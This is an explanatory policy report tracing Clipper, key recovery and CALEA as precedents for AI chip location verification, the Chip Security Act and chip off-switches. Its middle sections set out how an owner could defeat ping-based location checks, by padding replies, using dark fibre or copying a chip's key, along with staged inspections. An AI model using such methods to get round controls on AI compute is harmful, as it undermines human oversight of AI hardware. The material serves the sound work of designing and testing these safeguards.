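# Mandated AI safety mechanisms and the record of key escrow and exceptional access

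## Clipper, key recovery and CALEA: how the earlier mandates worked

Exceptional access is a capability, required by law and built in advance, that lets someone reach a user's data or control a user's system without the user's cooperation. The term comes from an American debate about encryption in the 1990s, when the federal government wanted police with a court order to remain able to understand wiretapped conversations. Governments have since required or proposed safety mechanisms for artificial intelligence, including kill switches, location checks on AI chips, operating licences without which a chip slows or stops, and watermarks on AI output. Critics expect these mechanisms to fail in the same ways as those from the 1990s.

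Three policies make up most of the precedent. The Clipper chip of 1993 encrypted telephone calls while the government kept a copy of the key. Key recovery, from 1996 to about 2000, was a broader set of schemes that let a third party reconstruct a key or the plaintext. CALEA, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, is still law and requires US carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps.

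### Encryption, keys and escrow

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of bits, can turn it back into plain text. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so an 80-bit key has about 17 million times as many possible values as a 56-bit one. In public-key encryption, each party has a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Digital signatures use a similar pair. The holder signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Public-key methods are inefficient for long messages, so most systems use them only to set up a session key, which is a symmetric key for one call or one file. If both sides destroy the session key afterwards, a later break-in does not expose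 the old conversation, a property called forward secrecy.

Key escrow means keeping a copy of a decryption key with a third party, who can release it to the government. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the fullest official study of the dispute, dates this use of "escrow" to the Clipper announcement. The term is a loose analogy to commercial escrow, in which an agent holds a deed or a sum of money under rules provided by the parties to the deal. People whose keys were in escrow could read the rules for releasing them but could not change them, and they would not know when an agent handed over a key.

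### A Clipper call, step by step

The Clinton administration inherited the problem in late 1992 and, by the National Research Council's account, saw three options. It could do nothing and risk losing the practical ability to wiretap. It could promote weak encryption, which would leave personal and business information exposed. Or it could promote strong encryption with the keys in escrow, and hope that a good product would shrink the market for products without escrow. It announced the escrow plan in April 1993, and in February 1994 the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the technical rules as the *Escrowed Encryption Standard*.

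The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it. Denning and Smid explain in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994) that the secrecy was meant to stop anyone from building a phone that used the government's strong cipher without the escrow. Dorothy Denning was an outside reviewer of the system and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, so this is an insiders' description. It is very precise about the mechanics, but they say that they do not assess how well the safeguards would work.

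The process began at the factory, where staff programmed the chips inside a secure government-grade facility with officers from both escrow agents present. Each chip received its own identifier and 80-bit device key, along with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. A workstation split each device key into two components using exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If the device key were 1011 and the first component a random 0110, the second would be 1101. Neither component alone reveals anything about the key, but applying exclusive-or to the two recovers 1011. NIST, one of the escrow agents, took the first set of components away on floppy disks, and the other agent, the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division, took the second.

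The published standard called for each agent to generate its own key component independently, but in the interim system that Denning and Smid describe, the agents supplied random seeds and one machine then produced the device key and both components. The complete key therefore existed in one place until staff ran a program to erase it.

To make a call, each party needed a device with a Clipper chip, such as the AT&T unit that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. One of them pressed a button. The two devices agreed on an 80-bit session key by a public-key method, sending only public values over the line. Each device passed the session key to its chip, and the chip built a law enforcement access field, or LEAF, the data that a Clipper device sent with each call so that officials could recover the key. The field had 128 bits in three parts:

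| Part of the LEAF | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted under the device key | 80 bits | Gives the session key to whoever holds the device key |
| Device identifier | 32 bits | Shows officials which device key to request |
| Escrow authenticator | 16 bits | Works as a checksum that exposes a missing or altered field |

The chip then encrypted all three parts together under the family key. Writing E for encryption, with the key as a subscript, the whole thing is

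LEAF = E<sub>family</sub>( E<sub>device</sub>(session key), identifier, authenticator ).

The receiving chip checked the authenticator, and the AT&T unit timed out if no valid LEAF arrived within a short time. The authenticator was a checksum of only 16 bits, and in 1994 the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed how to forge one. The receiving chip could not extract the session key from the LEAF, but it already had that key. Once the chip had accepted the LEAF, Skipjack encrypted the digitised voices in both directions.

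If police tapping a line under a court order suspected encryption, they ran the signal through a "decrypt processor", a PC with a special circuit board that held the family key. The processor decrypted the outer layer of the LEAF and displayed the device identifier. The agency sent that identifier to both escrow agents, along with the legal authority for the tap, its duration and the serial number of the decrypt processor. A government attorney also had to confirm that the tap was lawful. Two officers from each agent then opened double-locked safes and carried disks to the listening site by hand. The processor combined the agents' halves into the device key, used it to unlock the session key, and decrypted the call. One party's device key was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation and any recordings the police had made since the tap began.

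When the court order expired, the police had to erase the device key and confirm to the escrow agents that they had done so. This mattered because the key stayed the same for the life of the chip, so anyone who kept a copy could decrypt every call to or from that phone. The warrant's time limit therefore depended on erasure, audit logs and honest staff, not on the cryptography. The planned final version would have replaced the couriers with electronic delivery, with the aim of letting police start decrypting within two hours of a valid request.

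Buying Clipper products was voluntary. In the notice approving the standard, NIST (1994) said that the public was free to ignore it and that the administration would not propose laws to limit encryption. Even federal agencies could choose something else. But a buyer who wanted to talk to other Clipper phones had to accept escrow.

### Key recovery and the export lever

Clipper dealt with telephones, but by the mid-1990s the government was also trying to keep strong encryption out of web browsers and other mass-market software, mainly through export law. The United States controlled encryption as a munition, so a company needed permission to sell a strong product abroad. Software with short 40-bit keys could qualify for easier treatment. The National Research Council describes the administration's proposal to loosen export controls on stronger products if their keys were "properly escrowed".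 The controls had already reduced the supply of strong products to domestic customers too.

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) describes what the US government was asking for by then. The Commerce Department's regulations of December 1996, which it quotes, envisioned "a worldwide key management infrastructure". Private companies could act as recovery agents in place of government departments. A large firm could hold its own keys if it kept the people holding them well apart from the people using them, so that users would not learn of a request. In many designs, the software encrypted each session key a second time, in a form the agent could decrypt, and attached the result to the message, so no one had to store individual keys. This was the same method as Clipper's LEAF, but it did not need the chip. Agents had to answer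 government requests within two hours, day or night. A British proposal of March 1997 would have set the limit at one hour.

Officials argued that businesses needed key recovery anyway, because employees lose keys. Abelson and his co-authors thought this was true almost only of stored files. If the key to a phone call fails, the callers notice at once and their devices negotiate another. A company that loses a signature key can revoke it and issue a new one, so it doesn't need a spare, which someone could use to forge contracts. And a firm recovering its own files has no reason to hide this from the person who encrypted them. Customers wanted little of what the police wanted, and the export deal was an attempt to get companies to build the rest.

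The push ended in 2000. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from some US allies. The government relaxed its export controls the same year, and the paper lists further reasons for that: the European Union had loosened its own controls, American courts had ruled against the US ones, and commerce had come to depend on encryption. Abelson and colleagues also credit their own 1997 report with helping policymakers decide, which may well be right, though they are not neutral judges of it. NIST did not withdraw the Clipper standard until October 2015.

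### CALEA

CALEA puts the duty on the telephone company and leaves the customer's telephone alone. Under the U.S. Code's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), a carrier must make sure that its equipment can do the following once the government has a court order or other lawful authorisation:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, without taking in anyone else's;
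- give the government the call-identifying information that the carrier can reasonably get at;
- deliver both in a format that the government can send over its own lines to a site away from the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of everyone outside the order and the secrecy of the tap.

The Attorney General publishes estimates of how many simultaneous wiretaps carriers must be able to handle, and may reimburse some of their costs. Congress gave carriers four years to prepare, so the capability duties took effect in October 1998.

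No law enforcement agency may use the Act to require a particular design or forbid a feature. The industry can write its own technical standards, and under the Act's safe-harbour section a carrier that meets an accepted standard counts as compliant. The Act does not cover information services, and it mostly excludes encryption. A carrier has to decrypt what a subscriber has encrypted only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. An early draft would have made carriers deliver the plain text of any encrypted communication on their networks, but according to the National Research Council later drafts dropped this requirement. A working wiretap on a subscriber who uses her own encryption can therefore yield nothing intelligible, which is the gap that Clipper was meant to fill.

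CALEA's definitions, as reproduced on govinfo, allow the Federal Communications Commission to treat a service as a carrier if it replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service. The Commission later used this clause to extend the law to broadband.

Of these three policies, only CALEA was a mandate in the full sense. Clipper was a voluntary standard, and key recovery was a condition of export permission. CALEA was also technically the most modest, since it created no store of keys and left the design to industry. People who cite the 1990s as a record of failed mandates tend to treat the three policies as if they were the same.

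### The government's case

Officials had a reasonable worry, and the National Research Council's committee took it seriously. The committee had 16 members, 13 of them with security clearances, and according to Nextgov's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996) they included a retired deputy director of the NSA. The FBI gave the committee a list of cases that had relied on wiretaps: a Chicago gang's plan to shoot down an airliner, a defence procurement fraud that ended in 65 convictions, and the investigation of the spy Aldrich Ames. American courts authorised only about 1,000 wiretap orders a year, with some 2,500 conversations intercepted under each, but the alternatives had drawbacks. Defence lawyers can attack an informant's credibility more easily than they can dispute a recording of the defendant describing the crime, and planting a bug puts someone at risk.

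Speed was also a concern. The National Research Council's report describes a case in which the FBI, while listening to corrupt police officers, overheard what it believes was a police chief's plan to have a complainant murdered. Agents could not interpret the slang in time to prevent the killing. Encryption could cause a similar delay, or worse, on any tap.

In 1996 there was little evidence of actual harm from encryption. The committee found that encrypted voice calls had not yet been a significant problem for police. Encrypted files had come up in two cases that the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, had mentioned publicly, a terrorist plot in the Philippines and a child pornography investigation. Freeh also told the committee that prosecutors used stored records much more often than wiretaps, and the committee thought that encrypted files were arguably the larger threat. Clipper, however, was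 designed for telephones. In 1992 an FBI unit had warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, but Abelson and colleagues note that nothing like this happened. CALEA can explain little of that, since its requirements were not yet in force when the three years ended.

The National Research Council committee also distinguished escrowed encryption from weak encryption, which opponents commonly confused. Clipper's cipher was meant to be strong against everyone except the holders of the escrowed key. Escrow would also let users recover data they had locked themselves out of. The committee weighed this benefit against a "potentially lower degree of confidentiality", because escrow is designed to give an outsider access.

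The committee accepted the administration's aims but on balance opposed its approach. It advised that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government should relax export controls without abolishing them. It thought aggressive promotion of escrow was premature because nobody had run such a system at scale or shown that it would solve the worst problems police faced. It also thought that the push might well distort a young market, and that nobody knew how customers would react. It suggested that the government first try escrow on its own communications and learn from that. The committee conceded that wider use of encryption would make some police and intelligence work harder, but judged that the benefits outweighed this, partly because encryption also prevents crimes such as industrial espionage.

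### The critique in five premises

The technical case against exceptional access comes largely from one group of people. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists wrote the 1997 report, and all eleven wrote another in 2015, with four new co-authors, after FBI Director James Comey and British Prime Minister David Cameron had called for access to encrypted messages and devices. Their argument, the exceptional access critique, has five premises: mandated access adds flaws, creates concentrated targets, is evaded, erodes trust (so that customers look for substitutes) and expands beyond its original purpose. A mechanism might avoid one of these problems and still have another.

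The critique depends heavily on what governments were asking for. In 1997 they wanted secret access, within hours, to calls as well as files, through products in use everywhere. Abelson and colleagues argued that the difficulties came from those requirements and would arise under any design. A critique of a mechanism with milder requirements therefore needs a new argument. They were also writing about access to data, and mentioned control of a system only once, in 2015, when they compared exceptional access to a rule that all aeroplanes must be controllable from the ground. They said such a rule would be useful in a hijacking but is so complex and risky that nobody takes it seriously.

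"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) argued that adding a second way into a system creates more opportunities for error. Secure systems are hard to build even when their requirements are simple, and researchers had found weaknesses in most of the escrow proposals to date, including the NSA's. The paper did not blame incompetence, and said the NSA might be the best cryptographic organisation in the world. It also objected that storing keys for later use destroys forward secrecy. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) added that secrecy makes an access feature harder to test, and that wiretap functions had already been used for illegal taps. Unknown parties had used those in a Greek network to listen to senior officials, and insiders at Telecom Italia had apparently enabled the tapping of some 6,000 people.

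Key recovery creates concentrated targets because somebody has to hold the keys. A thief who steals a recovery agent's private key might get everyone's calls, not just one person's. Splitting keys, as Clipper did, lowers the risk, but the 1997 report estimates that it at least doubles the agents' costs, and the halves still have to be combined somewhere. Fast access adds to the risk. The United States alone has more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and an agent with two hours to respond has little time to check whether a request is genuine. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argues that the demand for speed would rule out keeping keys offline or splitting them, which are the normal precautions for such valuable secrets.

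The simplest premise is that criminals can evade a mandate by using software from a country that does not cooperate, or an app that ignores the rules. Abelson and colleagues doubt that a government could stop this without blocking such software at the border or making its use a crime. Denning and Smid, who supported Clipper, acknowledged that a person intent on avoiding the government could use another form of encryption, but said they worried more about rogue devices that could still communicate with legitimate ones. Whether evasion defeats a mandate depends on how many targets attempt it, and the National Research Council thought that criminals mostly use whatever the general public uses.

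Access mandates can also drive away law-abiding customers. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) asks whether German or French organisations would use a system that gave the US government access to their data when they could buy a local one that did not. It predicts that some companies would withdraw from countries with access rules, and that countries requiring every new app to pass a government check would fall behind. These market predictions come from computer scientists, who acknowledge that the economic costs are hard to quantify.

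The last premise, widening, gets the least support in the two papers. The 1997 paper deliberately left politics aside and kept to technical questions. The 2015 paper argued that if one government obtained access, others would demand it too. Britain was promising legislation, and China had hinted that it might follow. A British developer whose messaging app had users in China might then have to open it to the Chinese police. The 2015 paper also asked whether a duty written for messaging would extend to medical sensors, tractors and power grids, but left that question to legislators.

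## Location verification for AI chips

Location verification checks that an exported AI chip is in or near the place where it is supposed to be, in order to catch smugglers. Critics have compared it with the Clipper chip since members of Congress proposed it in May 2025, but it would not give the government access to anyone's messages.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In a typical smuggling operation, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told the news site Transformer that a shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000 (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Estimates of the total are very rough. *Can “Location Verification”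 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) reports an estimate of 100,000 chips for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs location checks, cites press reports that smugglers moved over $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips.

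The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls on AI chips with a small budget and outdated technology. Smugglers can forge paperwork and may be able to fool inspectors too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors accuse them of setting up dummy servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

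### The ping method

Satellite positioning looks like the obvious answer, but GPS signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. The procedure, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes, goes like this:

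1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge: a fresh number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the round trip took.
4. The server repeats the measurement, perhaps 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only add delay.
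5. Other landmarks do the same. Each result gives a circle around one landmark, and the chip should be somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.

The signature in step 2 is a form of attestation, which is a statement about a chip's identity or state, signed with a key inside the chip. Advanced AI chips already have this feature. Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer on the chip's behalf. Unlike Clipper, the method needs no escrow, because the landmark can check the signature with the chip's public key. According to an unsigned memo also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, most AI chips cannot handle the network exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine has to relay the messages, and the design must prevent that processor from signing anything itself.

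The distance calculation is simple:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal can have covered at most about 2,000 km of fibre there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. A radio or satellite link could be faster, up to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the same reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

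Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum is safer than assuming the slower speed of light in fibre, because no signal can exceed the vacuum speed, but it makes the test harder for honest owners to pass. To show that a chip is within 300 km, a landmark must receive a reply within 3 ms if it assumes fibre or 2 ms if it assumes a vacuum, and replies on real networks often take longer than either. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought the vacuum assumption would often fail to confirm nearby chips, perhaps more than half the time.

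Part of the problem is that internet traffic takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The route is 11,050 km long, while the direct distance is about 7,500 km. Operators can allow for detours by having the landmarks ping one another. They know the true distances between landmarks, so they can use the results to estimate how far away a machine with a given delay is likely to be in that region. This makes the circles smaller, but the limit is then based on statistics rather than a law of physics.

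### How an owner might cheat

Delaying a chip's reply can make the chip look farther from a landmark than it is, but not nearer. Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Singapore but runs it in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away. A signal from a landmark in Singapore to the chip and back takes at least 26 ms by fibre, and more than 17 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The company can delay the reply until 40 ms have passed, which would widen the circle of possible locations to a radius of 4,000 km, but it cannot get the reply to Singapore within 10 ms.

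A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location, because the chip might be far away or might be nearby on a bad connection. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that a long delay from a landmark in a forbidden region does not show that the chip is outside that region, since the owner could have added the delay. So the chip must show regularly that it is close to an approved landmark, and if it can't, officials have a reason to investigate. Mulligan notes that deliberately slowed replies would leave a suspiciously wide area of possible locations, perhaps the entire globe.

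Cheating with a faster connection is harder, but it is possible if the operators rely on calibrated delays, which reflect the detours and queues of ordinary internet traffic. A smuggler with a private line over unused cable, known as dark fibre, can avoid both and make the chip look closer than it is. This would not defeat the plain 200 km per millisecond rule, which already assumes a straight cable with no queues. A fast enough radio link might defeat that rule, but not the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone who takes over a landmark server could falsify the travel times.

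Copying the key defeats the method. If the company extracts the key from its chip in Shenzhen and puts it on a cheap computer in Singapore, that computer can answer every challenge with a valid signature in a millisecond or two. The landmark then measures the distance to the computer holding the key, and the chip could be anywhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by physical quirks of the hardware, and in small tests their technique recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy.

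A chip can't respond to a location ping until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so pings can't locate chips on a ship or in a warehouse. Much of the smuggling happens in transit. Officials could notice that a chip had never reported in only if they had a list of the chips that should be reporting, which is one reason IAPS wants a central registry as well as pings.

### Tests of the method

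The most detailed recent results come from Alpay and Alpay, who rented AI chips in commercial data centres and tried to verify their locations. To locate an Nvidia B200, they used 169 public measurement probes around the world. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 ms, which by the fibre rule put the chip within 79 km of that probe. Together, the probes placed it within 44 km of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. An older V100 chip could only be placed within 270 km of its stated location because the nearest reliable probe was farther away.

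An earlier test with fewer reference points went much worse. Only 30 of the 48 points gave a measurement, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test correctly accepted the claimed site in Sofia and rejected nine decoys, but it could not rule out Reykjavik. In the B200 test, the researchers discarded one of the 169 probes because its reply time was physically impossible, which showed that its registered location was wrong. Officials running an enforcement system would need to be sure where their own reference points were.

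These tests show that pings can locate a computer, given enough landmarks. They offer little evidence that the method would catch smugglers, because the machines' operators were not trying to cheat and the pings measured the distance to the host computer without using a key in the chip. The researchers used a separate timing fingerprint to identify the chip itself.

Other figures are broadly similar. The unsigned memo cites academic studies that achieved about 100 km accuracy with 80 landmarks in Europe and about the same with 450 in the United States, though neither study was about AI chips. IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. How much error is tolerable depends on the border. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, but Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a system that can tell Seoul from Qingdao might not be accurate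 enough to tell Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

Developers have built a rudimentary prototype of location verification on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google. Avellar and Grunewald think a working system could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible, but estimates that development would take two to four years and that precision would be relatively low.

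Location verification is inexpensive by the standards of the chip industry. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which matches Transformer's figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. The estimate in IAPS's own summary is lower, at under $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. These estimates exclude the cost of the investigators who would have to follow up each failed check.

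### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill that would turn this into a mandate has changed a good deal. As introduced in May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* required location verification on every covered chip before export. The latest public text is an amendment to the annual defence bill that Rep. Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would require a "chip security mechanism", and the Commerce Department could accept any of these:

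- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic assurances that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another operator that Commerce considers reliable. American companies must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal;
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds.

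The Act's second option, "attestations", consists of statements by companies and does not involve keys inside chips. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud provider running its own data centre in Malaysia might only have to vouch for its chips, while a little-known reseller might have to accept pings. The requirements cover only data-centre chips outside the United States. The Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or hardware changes, and it includes a waiver if the rules would put American chipmakers at too great a disadvantage.

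| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for exported chips | Location verification | A mechanism from the list above that can reliably reveal illegal diversion |
| Deadlines after enactment | 180 days | Report to Congress in 210 days, proposed rules in 270, final rule and requirement in one year |
| Reporting | Licence holders must promptly report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs |
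| Commerce's records | Commerce may record each chip's location and current end user, with information from licence holders | The same record, with information from anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security |
| Study of further mechanisms | Includes ways to check what a chip is computing and to alter how smuggled chips function | Drops both of these and concentrates on tampering and detecting diversion |

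The list of options first appeared in July 2025, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). An August version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) extended the deadline to a year but still required a mechanism that permitted location verification. Under the 2026 text, Commerce could rely on audits alone, in which case the chips would need no new function. News reports that the bill requires location trackers describe the original version more accurately than the current one.

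The duty also became looser between March and June 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which required mechanisms to allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires this only as far as it is consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations to Congress, so the department would largely decide how much it had to do.

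Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. The Super Micro case suggests that this objection is fair. Avellar and Grunewald describe a cheap alternative that might qualify under the Act's last option. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner whose chip was secretly in another country would struggle to deliver it in time.

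The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By July, senators were planning to add it to their version of the defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over 50 years, so measures attached to it have a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last the bills needed.

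Passage was still uncertain. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), one advocate of AI regulation put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%. As of 4 December, congressional leaders were expected to release the defence package within days, and its wording could still differ from the June text.

### The dispute over feasibility

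Chip companies have opposed the mandate from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups urged the House committee to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements, and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That was an odd description of the text the committee approved that month, which allowed ordinary audits, but it deserves more attention as an objection to pings.

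Nvidia, the association's most important member for this purpose, seems to have been less doubtful. Rep. Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do what the bill required. Foster said their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass and is recalling private conversations, so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

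But Nvidia had already acknowledged publicly in 2025 that a system for reporting limited data, including a chip's location, would be technically feasible to develop. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the mandate, has cited that statement against the trade groups. Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing location software based on communication delays, alongside a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that adding the function would not take much work, because the key and the communication hardware are already on the chips.

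The two sides are partly talking about different things. A cooperative owner's chip can answer a ping, and that is now hard to call infeasible. Catching an uncooperative owner who controls the building, the network and the chip is much harder, and the published tests did not attempt it. The National Research Council wanted a trial of key escrow first, and a comparable trial for chips would pay a team to try to defeat the ping checks. The June text requires only that Commerce study how easily people could defeat the mechanisms and what that would cost them. Its first report would be due two years after enactment, a year after the mandate took effect.

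## Kill switches in chips and in AI models

When a chip fails a location check, officials learn that it may be in the wrong country, but the chip keeps running. Some researchers want a manufacturer or regulator to be able to disable it. People call this a kill switch, but they also use the term for something very different, a legal requirement that AI developers be able to stop their own models.

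A chip off-switch disables a chip on command or when its permission to run lapses. The manufacturer or regulator controls the switch and can use it against the wishes of the chip's owner, who may be in another country. A shutdown duty legally requires an AI developer to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down its own model. The developer keeps the controls, so a government might order the developer to use them but could not operate them itself. US federal law currently mandates neither.

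### Operating licences

The usual design for a chip off-switch relies on an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares it to the product licence that unlocks paid software. Each data-centre AI chip would contain a security module, a protected circuit that controls whether the rest of the chip can run. In outline, it would work like this:

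1. Before the current licence runs out, the chip's owner requests a new one from the manufacturer or a regulator.
2. The licensor looks up the chip and, if it has no reason to refuse, signs a licence with its private key. The licence works only on that chip and only for a limited period.
3. The security module checks the signature. It also checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, is valid and up to date.
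4. The chip runs until the licence expires, and the owner has to ask again. If no valid licence arrives, the module blocks the chip from operating.

CNAS says a licensor might refuse a licence if, for example, the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export rules or the user had declined a legally required check on what the chip was computing. So licences could help enforce a location check, since a chip whose owner ignored the pings would eventually stop working.

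CNAS argues that none of this requires secret monitoring or insecure "back doors". The licensor would indeed learn little beyond which chips were requesting permission, but it could stop a machine even if its owner objected.

Much of the technology already exists. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and some companies already sell hardware with operating licences. But manufacturers generally did not design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS therefore proposed that chipmakers begin with a firmware update on exported chips, then make tampering visible to inspectors, and finally try to make it impossible. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Officials would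 also need a way to track who owned each chip.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

James Petrie, the former Intel engineer whom Mulligan consulted about location checks, has worked on two versions of the off-switch. The earlier one used firmware and chips' existing security hardware because this was the fastest way to get something working, but an attacker may need to defeat only one component. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip, each of which would check for permission independently.

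Each block would perform a minor but essential job, such as handling part of an addition or routing data by sending a packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without permission, the block would not do its job, and the chip's calculations would come out wrong.

A block requests permission by generating a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser, which signs a licence for each. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

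The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that a block using 128-bit nonces has about a 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> chance of repeating a nonce from an earlier licence.

The authoriser never has to send an "off" command, which is essential because nobody can reliably get a signal to a shielded chip that is in an unknown place and disconnected from the internet. However, honest owners depend on a steady supply of licences, and their chips would eventually stop too if the network failed. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

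The blocks would take up very little room. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or some 36,000 transistors, and the whole block needs fewer than 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

The main reason to prefer this design to firmware is that an attacker would have to disable thousands of separate circuits without damaging the working parts of the chip next to them, whereas attackers in computer security usually have to succeed only once. The goal is to stop even someone with a secret budget of $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, so an attack that worked on one chip after months in a laboratory would not matter much.

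The main design also has the advantage of keeping no secret on the chip, whereas a location check does keep one there. A thief who extracted the public key from a security block would gain nothing.

An attacker who found a flaw in the block's design, though, might get past all of the thousands of identical copies. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several types of block, including one that uses no cryptography. In that version, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 bits. They would then know about half of the 50 bits in the next licence and have to guess the other 25. That would take up to 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or about a year if the block allows one per second.

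None of this protects against theft of the authoriser's signing key. The proposal also does not settle who the authoriser should be, though it mentions national regulators or a group of countries under a treaty as possibilities. That is a reasonable limit for an engineering paper, but owners and foreign governments would probably care more about who the authoriser is than about the circuits.

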